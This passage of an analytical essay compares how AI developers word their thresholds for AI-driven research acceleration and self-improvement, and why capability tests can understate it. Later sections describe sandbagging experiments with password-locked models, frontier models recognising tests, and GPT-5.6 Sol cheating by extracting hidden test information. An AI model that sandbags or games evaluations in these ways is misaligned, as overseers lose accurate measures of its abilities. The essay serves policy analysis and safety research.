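The July revision came out of the question of whether a developer has crossed the threshold if the overall pace of AI progress is constant or even slowing, but dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it would not consider the threshold crossed in that case.

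Suppose that capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year. Without AI they would now rise by only 5, perhaps because the easier discoveries have run out, but AI research assistance keeps the pace at 10. Under the April wording, the laboratory has the required doubling, because its pace is twice the rate expected without AI, and it might well cross the threshold. Under the July wording, it would need 20 points a year, twice the fastest pace seen without AI, so it would fall short.

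Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep slowing research down about as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong argument that the pace will stay the same. The company wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI that speeds up research further, and a steady pace doesn't look like that. A steady pace also doesn't make the developer's checks fall behind any faster than before, and concern about that was one of the main reasons for the threshold.

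One objection is that a large acceleration may already be present but hidden. In the example, half of all progress depends on AI, so this potential is already in use rather than guessed from a test. Whether the pace stays flat depends on why research has slowed. If discoveries have become harder to make, the slowdown will probably last and Anthropic's argument is fairly strong. But if the cause is a shortage of chips, new data centres could end it and return progress without AI to 10 points a year. If AI still doubles that rate, the actual pace jumps to 20, and the laboratory reaches the required pace without any improvement in its models.

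A careful forecaster could predict this, though a company that just extends the flat trend would not. Because the clause covers expected acceleration, a company that knows its data centres will open in six months should arguably consider the threshold already met. The word "expect" can therefore fix much of the problem, but only if the company estimates how much AI is contributing while the overall pace stays steady, which is the hardest quantity to measure.

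I think Anthropic's rule is defensible for the danger that progress will outrun safety work, but it goes further than its reason does.

Anthropic says only that there "could be" a strong argument for a continued flat trend, yet it makes no exception for cases where that argument is weak. Some of the other dangers also grow while the pace stays flat, because a laboratory that depends on AI for half its progress gives AI systems many chances to interfere with the work. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings covers part of this risk, since it depends on how much people rely on the systems and what the systems can access.

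The July wording has a practical advantage, because comparing the current pace with a past one requires only the scores. If the pace hasn't doubled, Anthropic can rule out an observed doubling without estimating AI's contribution, though it still has to consider whether it expects one.

### How Anthropic applied the test in 2026

Mythos Preview came out in April, the same month as version 3.1. Anthropic's case that the model fell short of a doubling relied largely on the observed productivity gain being far smaller than the fortyfold gain it thought necessary. Anthropic also used a small staff survey and a calculation with its version of the ECI. The fortyfold figure is doubtful, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it entirely, because Redwood Research's central estimate for a fourfold speed-up of the staff also fell short of a doubling.

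Anthropic had still not declared the threshold met when it published its August Risk Report. Its September findings for Claude Opus 5.5 were negative on both the replacement clause and observed acceleration. Those findings alone don't settle whether Anthropic should have expected a doubling, because a company that has seen no doubling so far can still have good reason to expect one.

The wording of the clauses makes the two November statements easier to reconcile. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked whether that one model met the threshold. This would have been the right question under version 3.0, when the threshold concerned what "a model" could do. Since April, however, the replacement clause has referred to Anthropic's models together, and the acceleration clause to the pace of progress, which no single model determines. A finding about one model can therefore no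 longer show that the company is below the threshold.

In the prospectus amendment, Anthropic gave as grounds its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, which closely match the threshold's wording, "observe or expect". The expectation may have been decisive, because METR had found that the pace had nearly, but not quite, doubled. A company that expected the pace to keep rising could still declare the threshold met. If so, Anthropic would have made the declaration earlier than it could have from observation alone, though perhaps only by a few months.

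Anthropic apparently did not cross the threshold through the replacement clause. According to The Straits Times, Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future. So the company's position at the end of November was that the pace of progress had doubled or soon would, but people were still needed to do the research.

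There is less public information about what the declaration set off. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This is weak evidence for any particular safeguard. The Straits Times reports more concretely that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back the full internal deployment of one of them. Anthropic also delayed its next training run and moved staff to security work, after which it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei described the training delay as proactive, not a response to any incident.

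These steps could change whether Anthropic meets the threshold. If it uses its new models later or less, it should expect less acceleration from them, and a long enough delay could bring the forecast back below a doubling. Version 3.4 has no rule for this case, so it is unclear whether a developer that meets the threshold because of a forecast stops meeting it once the forecast falls below a doubling.

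## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers word their thresholds

Anthropic's threshold covers an ability, an observed acceleration and a forecast. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not formally include forecasts, and they combine ability and observed acceleration in ways that sometimes make it unclear which one counts.

### "Impact" at OpenAI's High level

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline.

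OpenAI probably uses "impact" in its High threshold to mean the impact a model would have if every researcher used it, which is potential acceleration with the user and the extent of use specified. It introduces its thresholds in general as things an AI system "might be able to" do, and it defines the whole category as the ability to accelerate AI research. It also wants to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities during development and before deployment, when there is little impact to observe. However, "impact" ordinarily means an effect that something has had. On that reading, High would depend on realized acceleration, and a model that nobody uses could not reach it.

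The two readings can be months apart. Suppose OpenAI finishes such a model in January but lets only a tenth of its researchers use it until June, because chips are scarce. The model reaches High in January if ability is enough, but only in June if the effect has to be visible. The only specific safeguard OpenAI lists for High in self-improvement is a higher security standard, which mainly protects against theft. A thief who copied the weights in February would get the model's full ability, so waiting until June to apply the standard would defeat its purpose.

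OpenAI lists nothing for this level about the model's use inside the company, though it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. The omission is surprising because a model that speeds up research does so mostly through internal use. OpenAI partly addresses this by planning to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any tracked category.

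OpenAI intends its High threshold as a warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and it wants its large investments in safety research, operations and security to be well advanced by then. The acceleration at this level is probably modest. Even if we generously assume that an assistant let every researcher work twice as fast, Redwood Research's conversion would give only about 1.3 times the baseline pace of AI progress. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, accordingly judges that the threshold is not too high, because models below it aren't frightening in the self-improvement category.

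OpenAI may already have reached High on either reading. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents still contributed less effort than people. But a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of an engineer's. Use was also very uneven, which matters because High refers to every researcher, and an average can include many who get little help. The median researcher who used coding agents spent a little over $600 a day on them at list prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000.

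### Two indicators for Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

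OpenAI's superhuman-agent criterion concerns potential, so a model that met it would be at Critical even if OpenAI never used it after training. The fivefold speed-up is an outcome that can occur only if OpenAI uses the model.

In principle, a laboratory could reach the fivefold pace while people still did part of the research, but Redwood Research's conversion suggests that this part would be small. If computing power is unchanged, staff must work about 34 times as fast for AI progress to be five times as fast. By the formula for the invented laboratory, people could then be doing at most about 3% of the work. The laboratory would therefore reach the fivefold pace only when automation was nearly complete, which makes this threshold more useful as a backstop, in case OpenAI's tests failed to detect a superhuman agent, than as an early warning.

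If the laboratory also had five times as much computing power for experiments, a roughly ninefold speed-up of the staff would be enough. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the model or the new data centres had caused the improvement. Its wording requires the model to be the cause but gives no method for determining this.

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same rule applies to cybersecurity, where it has already become relevant. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept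 its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and left many Astra workloads paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. The company did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI slowed down before it was sure, which was reasonable because even a hint of a dangerous ability justifies caution. Acting early on the lagging indicator for self-improvement would be harder. After one unusually fast generation of models, the company would have to decide whether to halt its most successful research because the pace might last.

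Astra's cybersecurity rating doesn't determine its self-improvement level, which has its own thresholds. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a broader OpenAI statement from later in September that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". The statement is good evidence that OpenAI did not believe it had met the lagging indicator. It is weaker evidence about the leading indicator, because a company could have an agent capable of superhuman research without letting it run research on its own. The statement also doesn't settle whether the High threshold had been met.

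### The case against the Critical threshold, and for it

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI certifies itself. The post proposes halting development at a fixed time horizon instead.

The objection about lateness concerns the lagging indicator, under which the post estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI had to act. The estimate is reasonable. If "several months" means six, a fivefold pace would bring two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate, and the climb to that pace would add more. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI's own example, the company would have built about six new generations of models by then, or about three if "several" means three months. The post also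 points out that Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace.

OpenAI can answer that it doesn't have to wait for realized acceleration, because a superhuman agent is enough to meet its threshold. That depends on how well the company can recognise such an agent in a test. Research may also accelerate before a superhuman agent exists. Chan, Winter and colleagues think one developer could run millions of expert-level AI researchers. Together, these might speed up research a great deal even if each was no better than a good human researcher, and it is not clear that OpenAI would call any one of them superhuman.

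The word "sustainably" is also ambiguous. The LessWrong post takes it to mean that the pace must already have lasted several months. It could also mean a pace the company can keep up for several months, which OpenAI could judge after the first fast generation. The lagging indicator would then include a forecast, which would remove much of the delay, but OpenAI doesn't commit to this reading.

The complaint about measurement is harder to answer because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to match one release with another or specify the number of months. The step from o1 to o3 is only an example, and a new model might improve that much at mathematics but hardly at all at anything else. "Superhuman" is also imprecise because OpenAI does not specify whether the agent must beat the average researcher or the best, or how much computing power it may use.

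One advantage of a large ratio is that a rough measurement can suffice. Suppose a developer can measure the pace of progress only to within a factor of 1.5. A measured doubling might be anything from 1.3 to 3 times the baseline, so it could be a false alarm. A measured fivefold pace would be at least 3.3 times the baseline, which is a dramatic acceleration by any standard. Since Critical requires a halt to development, a false alarm could stop work unnecessarily, so OpenAI has some reason to want strong evidence. But this supports a demanding outcome threshold only if a less demanding threshold triggers other safeguards earlier. High is supposed to do that, and its only specific safeguard for self-improvement is better security.

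The post also objects to self-certification, noting that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This complaint is about who applies the threshold, so it would be just as serious if the wording were perfect. Vague wording makes the problem worse, though, because it gives a company more freedom to decide in its own favour.

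### A second OpenAI document and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's newer document discusses self-improvement as one source of loss of control, a risk it divides into three tiers. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection and has broadly the impact of an expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks. At the third, it surpasses the most expert people on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. No tier mentions the pace of research, so a model that doubled the pace but was easy to monitor would not clearly belong in the second or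 third. The document applies mainly to models that OpenAI deploys externally, and only in some cases to internal ones. OpenAI presents it as the framework that California's law requires, so OpenAI's thresholds for faster research seem to exist only in the voluntary document.

OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a single round of elicitation (trying to bring out what a model can do) as a lower bound on the model's abilities. This approach is close to the default that Anthropic dropped from its own policy, and it partly answers the complaint that safeguards would come too late. If OpenAI applied the same caution to self-improvement, a plausible case that an agent was superhuman could be enough for it to treat the agent as Critical. However, the passage describes past practice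 and does not commit OpenAI to continuing it.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which Axios notes mostly dates back to 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by the beginning of December, but OpenAI has published safeguards and proposals separately. On 18 November, it described measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They include training without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. These measures cover how models are handled and don't define a new threshold for research automation.

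People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, call for shared limits that developers may pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations.

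A limit on perplexity would be based on capability, so a developer could apply it before any acceleration occurred. But perplexity is a very indirect measure of research ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning probably contributes a lot to a model's usefulness as a researcher. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how much they would speed up a laboratory.

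### Google DeepMind: from "could" to "has been used"

Google DeepMind began with a threshold on potential acceleration and later moved to one on realized acceleration. In version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, a model reached the lower of two levels in machine-learning research if it "could significantly accelerate AI research" at a leading laboratory "if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. A model could therefore qualify before anyone had used it. Google also counted abilities that foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding would add.

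In version 2.0, of February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) changed the condition to a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. Either ability or observed effect was now enough to meet the condition. The lower number relaxes the threshold less than it appears to, because better algorithms are only part of AI progress. If research accounts for two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress makes AI progress about 2.3 times as fast.

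Seven months later, Google changed the threshold from potential to realized acceleration. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", resulting in AI progress substantially faster than "historical rates". Google also dropped the example of a doubling and the reference to the years 2020–2024, which gives it more freedom to decide how much acceleration is substantial and which past period to compare it with. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps exactly this wording, and its list of changes mentions neither of the research levels.

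It is unclear whether Google meant to change the substance. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind still described the levels as covering models that "could accelerate AI research and development". It also still defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm, and a record of use isn't a capability. If Google had two copies of a model and its researchers used only one, both would have the same abilities, but under the present wording only the one in use could reach the level.

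Two passages in the framework suggest a reason for the change. For most dangerous abilities, Google expects that outsiders may try much harder to bring them out than its own testers do, but it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. Its own progress may therefore be a good guide to what anyone could achieve with the model. Google also expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into a laboratory's working methods than from a model alone. If so, testing the model by itself might reveal little.

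These are good reasons to use Google's own progress as evidence, which Google writes it may do in addition to testing, but weaker reasons to make acceleration part of the definition. Even a company that puts enormous effort into research can take months to hand the work over to a new model. In the invented laboratory, the observed speed at 30% adoption was 1.19, while the potential was 2.17. Google's argument holds once its staff use the model for nearly everything it can do, but by then most of the acceleration has already happened.

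The new wording also fits badly with Google's safeguards. Version 3.0 required a review of the safety case before large-scale internal deployment. Version 3.1 refers instead to high-risk internal deployment and gives automating machine-learning research as an example. This is an improvement, because a small deployment can also be dangerous. But the safety case is due only for a model that has reached a critical level, and a model can reach the acceleration level only after people have used it to accelerate research. The first deployment that speeds up research would therefore go ahead without the review intended for it. Each new model also starts without a record of use, so on a literal reading even the successor of a model at this level would begin below it, though Google would presumably not apply the rule that way.

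Two other provisions reduce the problem. Google sets alert thresholds slightly before its critical levels, to flag that a model may reach one before the next assessment. Crossing an alert threshold leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, usually with safeguards. An alert can rest on expert judgement as well as test results, so a forecast can prompt these steps even though it can't meet the critical level. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Google will assess such models periodically, including their high-risk internal uses. This level depends on ability, so it could apply before any acceleration, but it doesn't concern the speed of research.

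Google has always defined its automation level by what a model can do. In version 1.0, the model had to be able to fully automate the whole process of AI R&D at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Since version 3.0, it has had to be able to take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly the same cost. "Any team" could mean one team or every team. If one is enough, a model that could take over a small group's narrow speciality would qualify, perhaps years before a model could take over every group's work. Google more likely means every team, since it recommends the fourth of RAND's five security levels here, one level higher than for acceleration, on the grounds that someone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach far greater capabilities.

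Google's cost limit makes its level harder to reach in one respect than Anthropic's replacement clause, which allows the models to cost up to five times as much as the staff.

A model that could double the pace of progress, but could not automate a whole team's work, is below both of Google's levels until Google has used it to double the pace. Under version 2.0 of Google's framework, it would have reached the lower level. Anthropic's policy has had a similar gap since April 2026, but a forecast that the pace will double can be enough to reach its threshold.

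### Other developers

Amazon's threshold concerns AI able to replace human researchers. Like Google's automation level, it depends on what the AI can do. If Amazon means all of its researchers, the threshold is a late one, because a model could do most of their work, and speed up research considerably, without being able to replace them all.

METR's 2025 comparison also listed Microsoft's policy as covering AI R&D, but not Meta's or xAI's. A developer without an AI R&D threshold might still respond to faster research under its rules for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but only once its models had become dangerous in those fields.

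Across these texts, conditions about replacing researchers depend on what an AI system can do, while conditions about the pace of progress have mostly moved towards observed results. Only Anthropic lets a forecast alone meet the threshold.

| Developer and level | Date | Operative words | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | April 2025 | Impact equivalent to a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Capability or outcome, depending on the meaning of "impact" |
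| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | April 2025 | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | April 2025 | Generational improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, "sustainably for several months" | Outcome |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, lower research level | May 2024 | "Could significantly accelerate AI research", if deployed widely | Capability |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, lower research level | February 2025 | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | Capability, or use with an outcome |
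| Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1, acceleration | September 2025 and April 2026 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" | Use with an outcome |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1, automation | September 2025 and April 2026 | "Can fully automate the work of any team" | Capability |
| Amazon | 2025 | Able to replace human researchers | Capability |
| Anthropic 3.4, replacement | July 2026 | "Would be able to" substitute for the whole research staff | Capability |
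| Anthropic 3.4, acceleration | July 2026 | "Observe or expect" a doubling of the pace | Outcome or forecast |

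## Estimating potential acceleration, and why tests can understate it

A threshold that depends on what a model can do requires an estimate of potential acceleration, usually before anyone has seen research speed up. A developer chooses some research tasks, gives the model tools and computing power, compares its results with people's, and works out what this would mean for a whole research organisation. In the formula for the invented laboratory, the developer needs *f*, the share of the research work that the model can do, and *s*, how much faster than people it does that work. Hardly any test measures either number directly. Each step can also introduce errors, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

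### Choosing the tasks

Most tests of research ability use tasks that a program can score. RE-Bench, one of the best-known suites, has seven machine-learning research engineering problems, with time limits that allow AI agents to be compared with human experts. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon used RE-Bench to decide whether a model had reached the company's AI R&D threshold. The model gets partly finished code, a limited computing budget and a goal, then changes the code and reruns the scoring program without help.

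In one problem, Nova 2.0 Lite had to repair a language model with a damaged layer, using a smaller intact model as a reference. It tried to copy the smaller model's weights across, which failed because the dimensions didn't match. In another, it had to make a training script run faster without changing the resulting model, and it found a valid solution only by trial and error. Amazon concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the threshold. It published descriptions of these attempts but no RE-Bench scores, so readers can't tell how far below the threshold the model was.

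Automatic scoring makes a test easy to repeat, but someone must first decide what counts as success, and in real research that decision is often a large part of the job. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and barely test generating and choosing ideas. Real projects also have vaguer goals, last longer and depend on other projects. A model with a perfect score may therefore be able to do nearly all of the engineering but an unknown share of the other work, so *f* remains unknown. Some tasks also come from public sources that may be in the model's training data, so a high score can partly reflect memory.

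Anthropic runs a similar test on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

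The figure of 52 measures how fast the finished program runs, not how quickly Claude wrote it, so it would be a mistake to use it as the value of *s*. A person with a month instead of a day might also get well beyond 4. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. The test is more useful for comparing models. In less than a year, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it, at least on this kind of task.

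Tests also become too easy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models get nearly all the available points. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce published results from a paper's code and data, AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Once a test is saturated, a model that barely passes every task gets the same score as one that could do much harder work. The test then understates the better model's ability, and a developer can no longer use it to show that a model is below a threshold.

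### Equipping and running the model

Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do, through better tools and prompts, further training, more computing power or more time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability describes only a test configuration if it omits the elicitation conditions. For example, changing only the scaffold improved Claude Opus 4.6's result on Anthropic's kernel task by a factor of 2.2.

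The computing budget can matter as much as the tools. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They allowed far more tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, than evaluators normally do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, about 78 times a typical published limit of 64,000. They also let the models summarise earlier work when they ran out of room for more text, and submit revised answers.

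On several benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and the FrontierMath problems, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. At large budgets, newer models generally scored higher than older ones, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A developer that always tests with the same small budget may therefore understate both its latest model's capability and how much that model improved on the previous one. The techniques were deliberately simple, so more specialised tools might have raised scores further.

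These results don't transfer directly to AI research. In one version of the experiment, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct and could keep trying until it was. A researcher with an unsolved question doesn't get this feedback. McFadyen and colleagues also tested the models without it, and removing it made a considerable difference on some benchmarks. A result is also weak evidence of acceleration if the model needs computing power that costs fifty times a researcher's salary to solve the problem. It shows that the model has the ability, but no company could afford to use the model that way for all its work.

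Testers have days or weeks, whereas a developer's staff may use a model for many months and learn which tasks to give it, how to divide them and how to check the results. They may also build tools that didn't exist during the test. A fair estimate of potential should allow for improvements within the stated period, but testers have to guess what those will be. Krishna and colleagues report that when METR reviewed Amazon's results for Nova 2.0 Lite, it also received information that helped it rule out severe under-elicitation. This is a sensible check, but moderate under-elicitation could still have occurred.

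### Models that hold back

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reviews experiments with models trained to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. In other experiments, researchers added increasing amounts of noise to models. Models that weren't sandbagging got steadily worse, but some that were sandbagging improved, probably because the noise disrupted whatever was suppressing their performance. The effect may be weaker on harder benchmarks.

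Elicitation can therefore defeat some kinds of sandbagging. But the researchers had created the password locks themselves and knew what ability to look for. Their success is weaker evidence that elicitation would work on a model that learned to hold back in some other way during training, especially if nobody knows how capable it is.

A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. Their warning concerns tests for misaligned behaviour, but a model that recognises those could presumably recognise a research test too. Some models, however, use their knowledge of the test environment to get a higher score.

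### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, here the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. It defines cheating as attempting to exploit a bug in the test environment, or to use a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

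The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

In working time, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. A model that can do day-and-a-half tasks is a useful assistant, but it might take over whole projects if it could do seven-week ones.

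Counting cheating as success overstates the model's value for research, because an unsolved research question has no hidden answer to extract. But counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the problem is partly one of elicitation.

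METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. This approach is reasonable when models improve gradually, but it would work less well for a model that was a sudden leap ahead, which is when a developer would most need a reliable test.

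### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had people judge the agents' work instead of scoring it automatically. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credits for chips, and open web access. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

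They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering the research required. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for practical matters such as a bug in the agent software. Kirgis and colleagues had asked eleven of their co-authors for predictions beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

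The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They began with ideas much like the original authors', but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the flaws human experts later found, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents needed to rethink the experiments, but they mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

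More computing power alone would probably not have fixed these papers, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Better scaffolding might have helped, but the team had already tried to make the agents explore for longer, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold failed in nearly all the same ways. These results make weak elicitation a less likely explanation than it would be for a single poor score.

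Still, there were only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a known score, which is the most important gap for estimating potential acceleration. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a model could do a large share of the work without being able to write a good conference paper.

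Anthropic's own evidence is fairly consistent with this. In one project, Claude agents investigated how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, using a numerical score that people had set up. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as the two researchers if each worked an ordinary week, so their advantage may have come partly from running many copies at once. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

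Anthropic also examined 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It asked various models what they would have done next, and another copy of Claude compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments, and where the researcher's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So the models' judgement is improving, but it probably isn't yet good enough to replace a competent researcher's.

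The rejected papers are much stronger evidence that AI cannot replace researchers than that it cannot double the pace of progress. A researcher can tell an agent to use a better dataset or drop a bad idea, and a test of agents working alone leaves out this guidance. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February 2026 report, makes the same objection to Anthropic's reasoning. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. A developer that tests only for complete automation will miss much of the potential acceleration that comes before it.

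### Asking the staff

Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it based its February finding about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. This question has an advantage over a benchmark because the respondents know what the job involves and can allow for tools that nobody has built yet.

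However, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered respondents who put the chance at 1% as well as those who put it at 49%. Five respondents initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. After these conversations, fifteen of the sixteen respondents put the chance below 50%, and one never answered the question directly.

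METR did not find that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure could still bias the result, because Anthropic followed up with the people whose answers implied more risk. This could reveal that they had overestimated the model, but not that others had underestimated it. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was a main input to the decision on the AI R&D safety level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

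Respondents may also have too little experience with the model. METR has found in experiments that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly, and their estimates of the upper limit of a model they have hardly used are especially doubtful. METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this mostly on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that anyone had automated a risky field with the model during months of public use.

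A comparison with the Mythos Preview survey suggests that the method is noisy. Before the follow-up, five of 16 participants had given Opus 4.6 at least an even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. At most five of 18 said the same of Mythos Preview, clearly the stronger model. The share probably fell because the wording differed or the participants had different ideas of the job. With so few people, one changed answer also shifts the result by about six percentage points.

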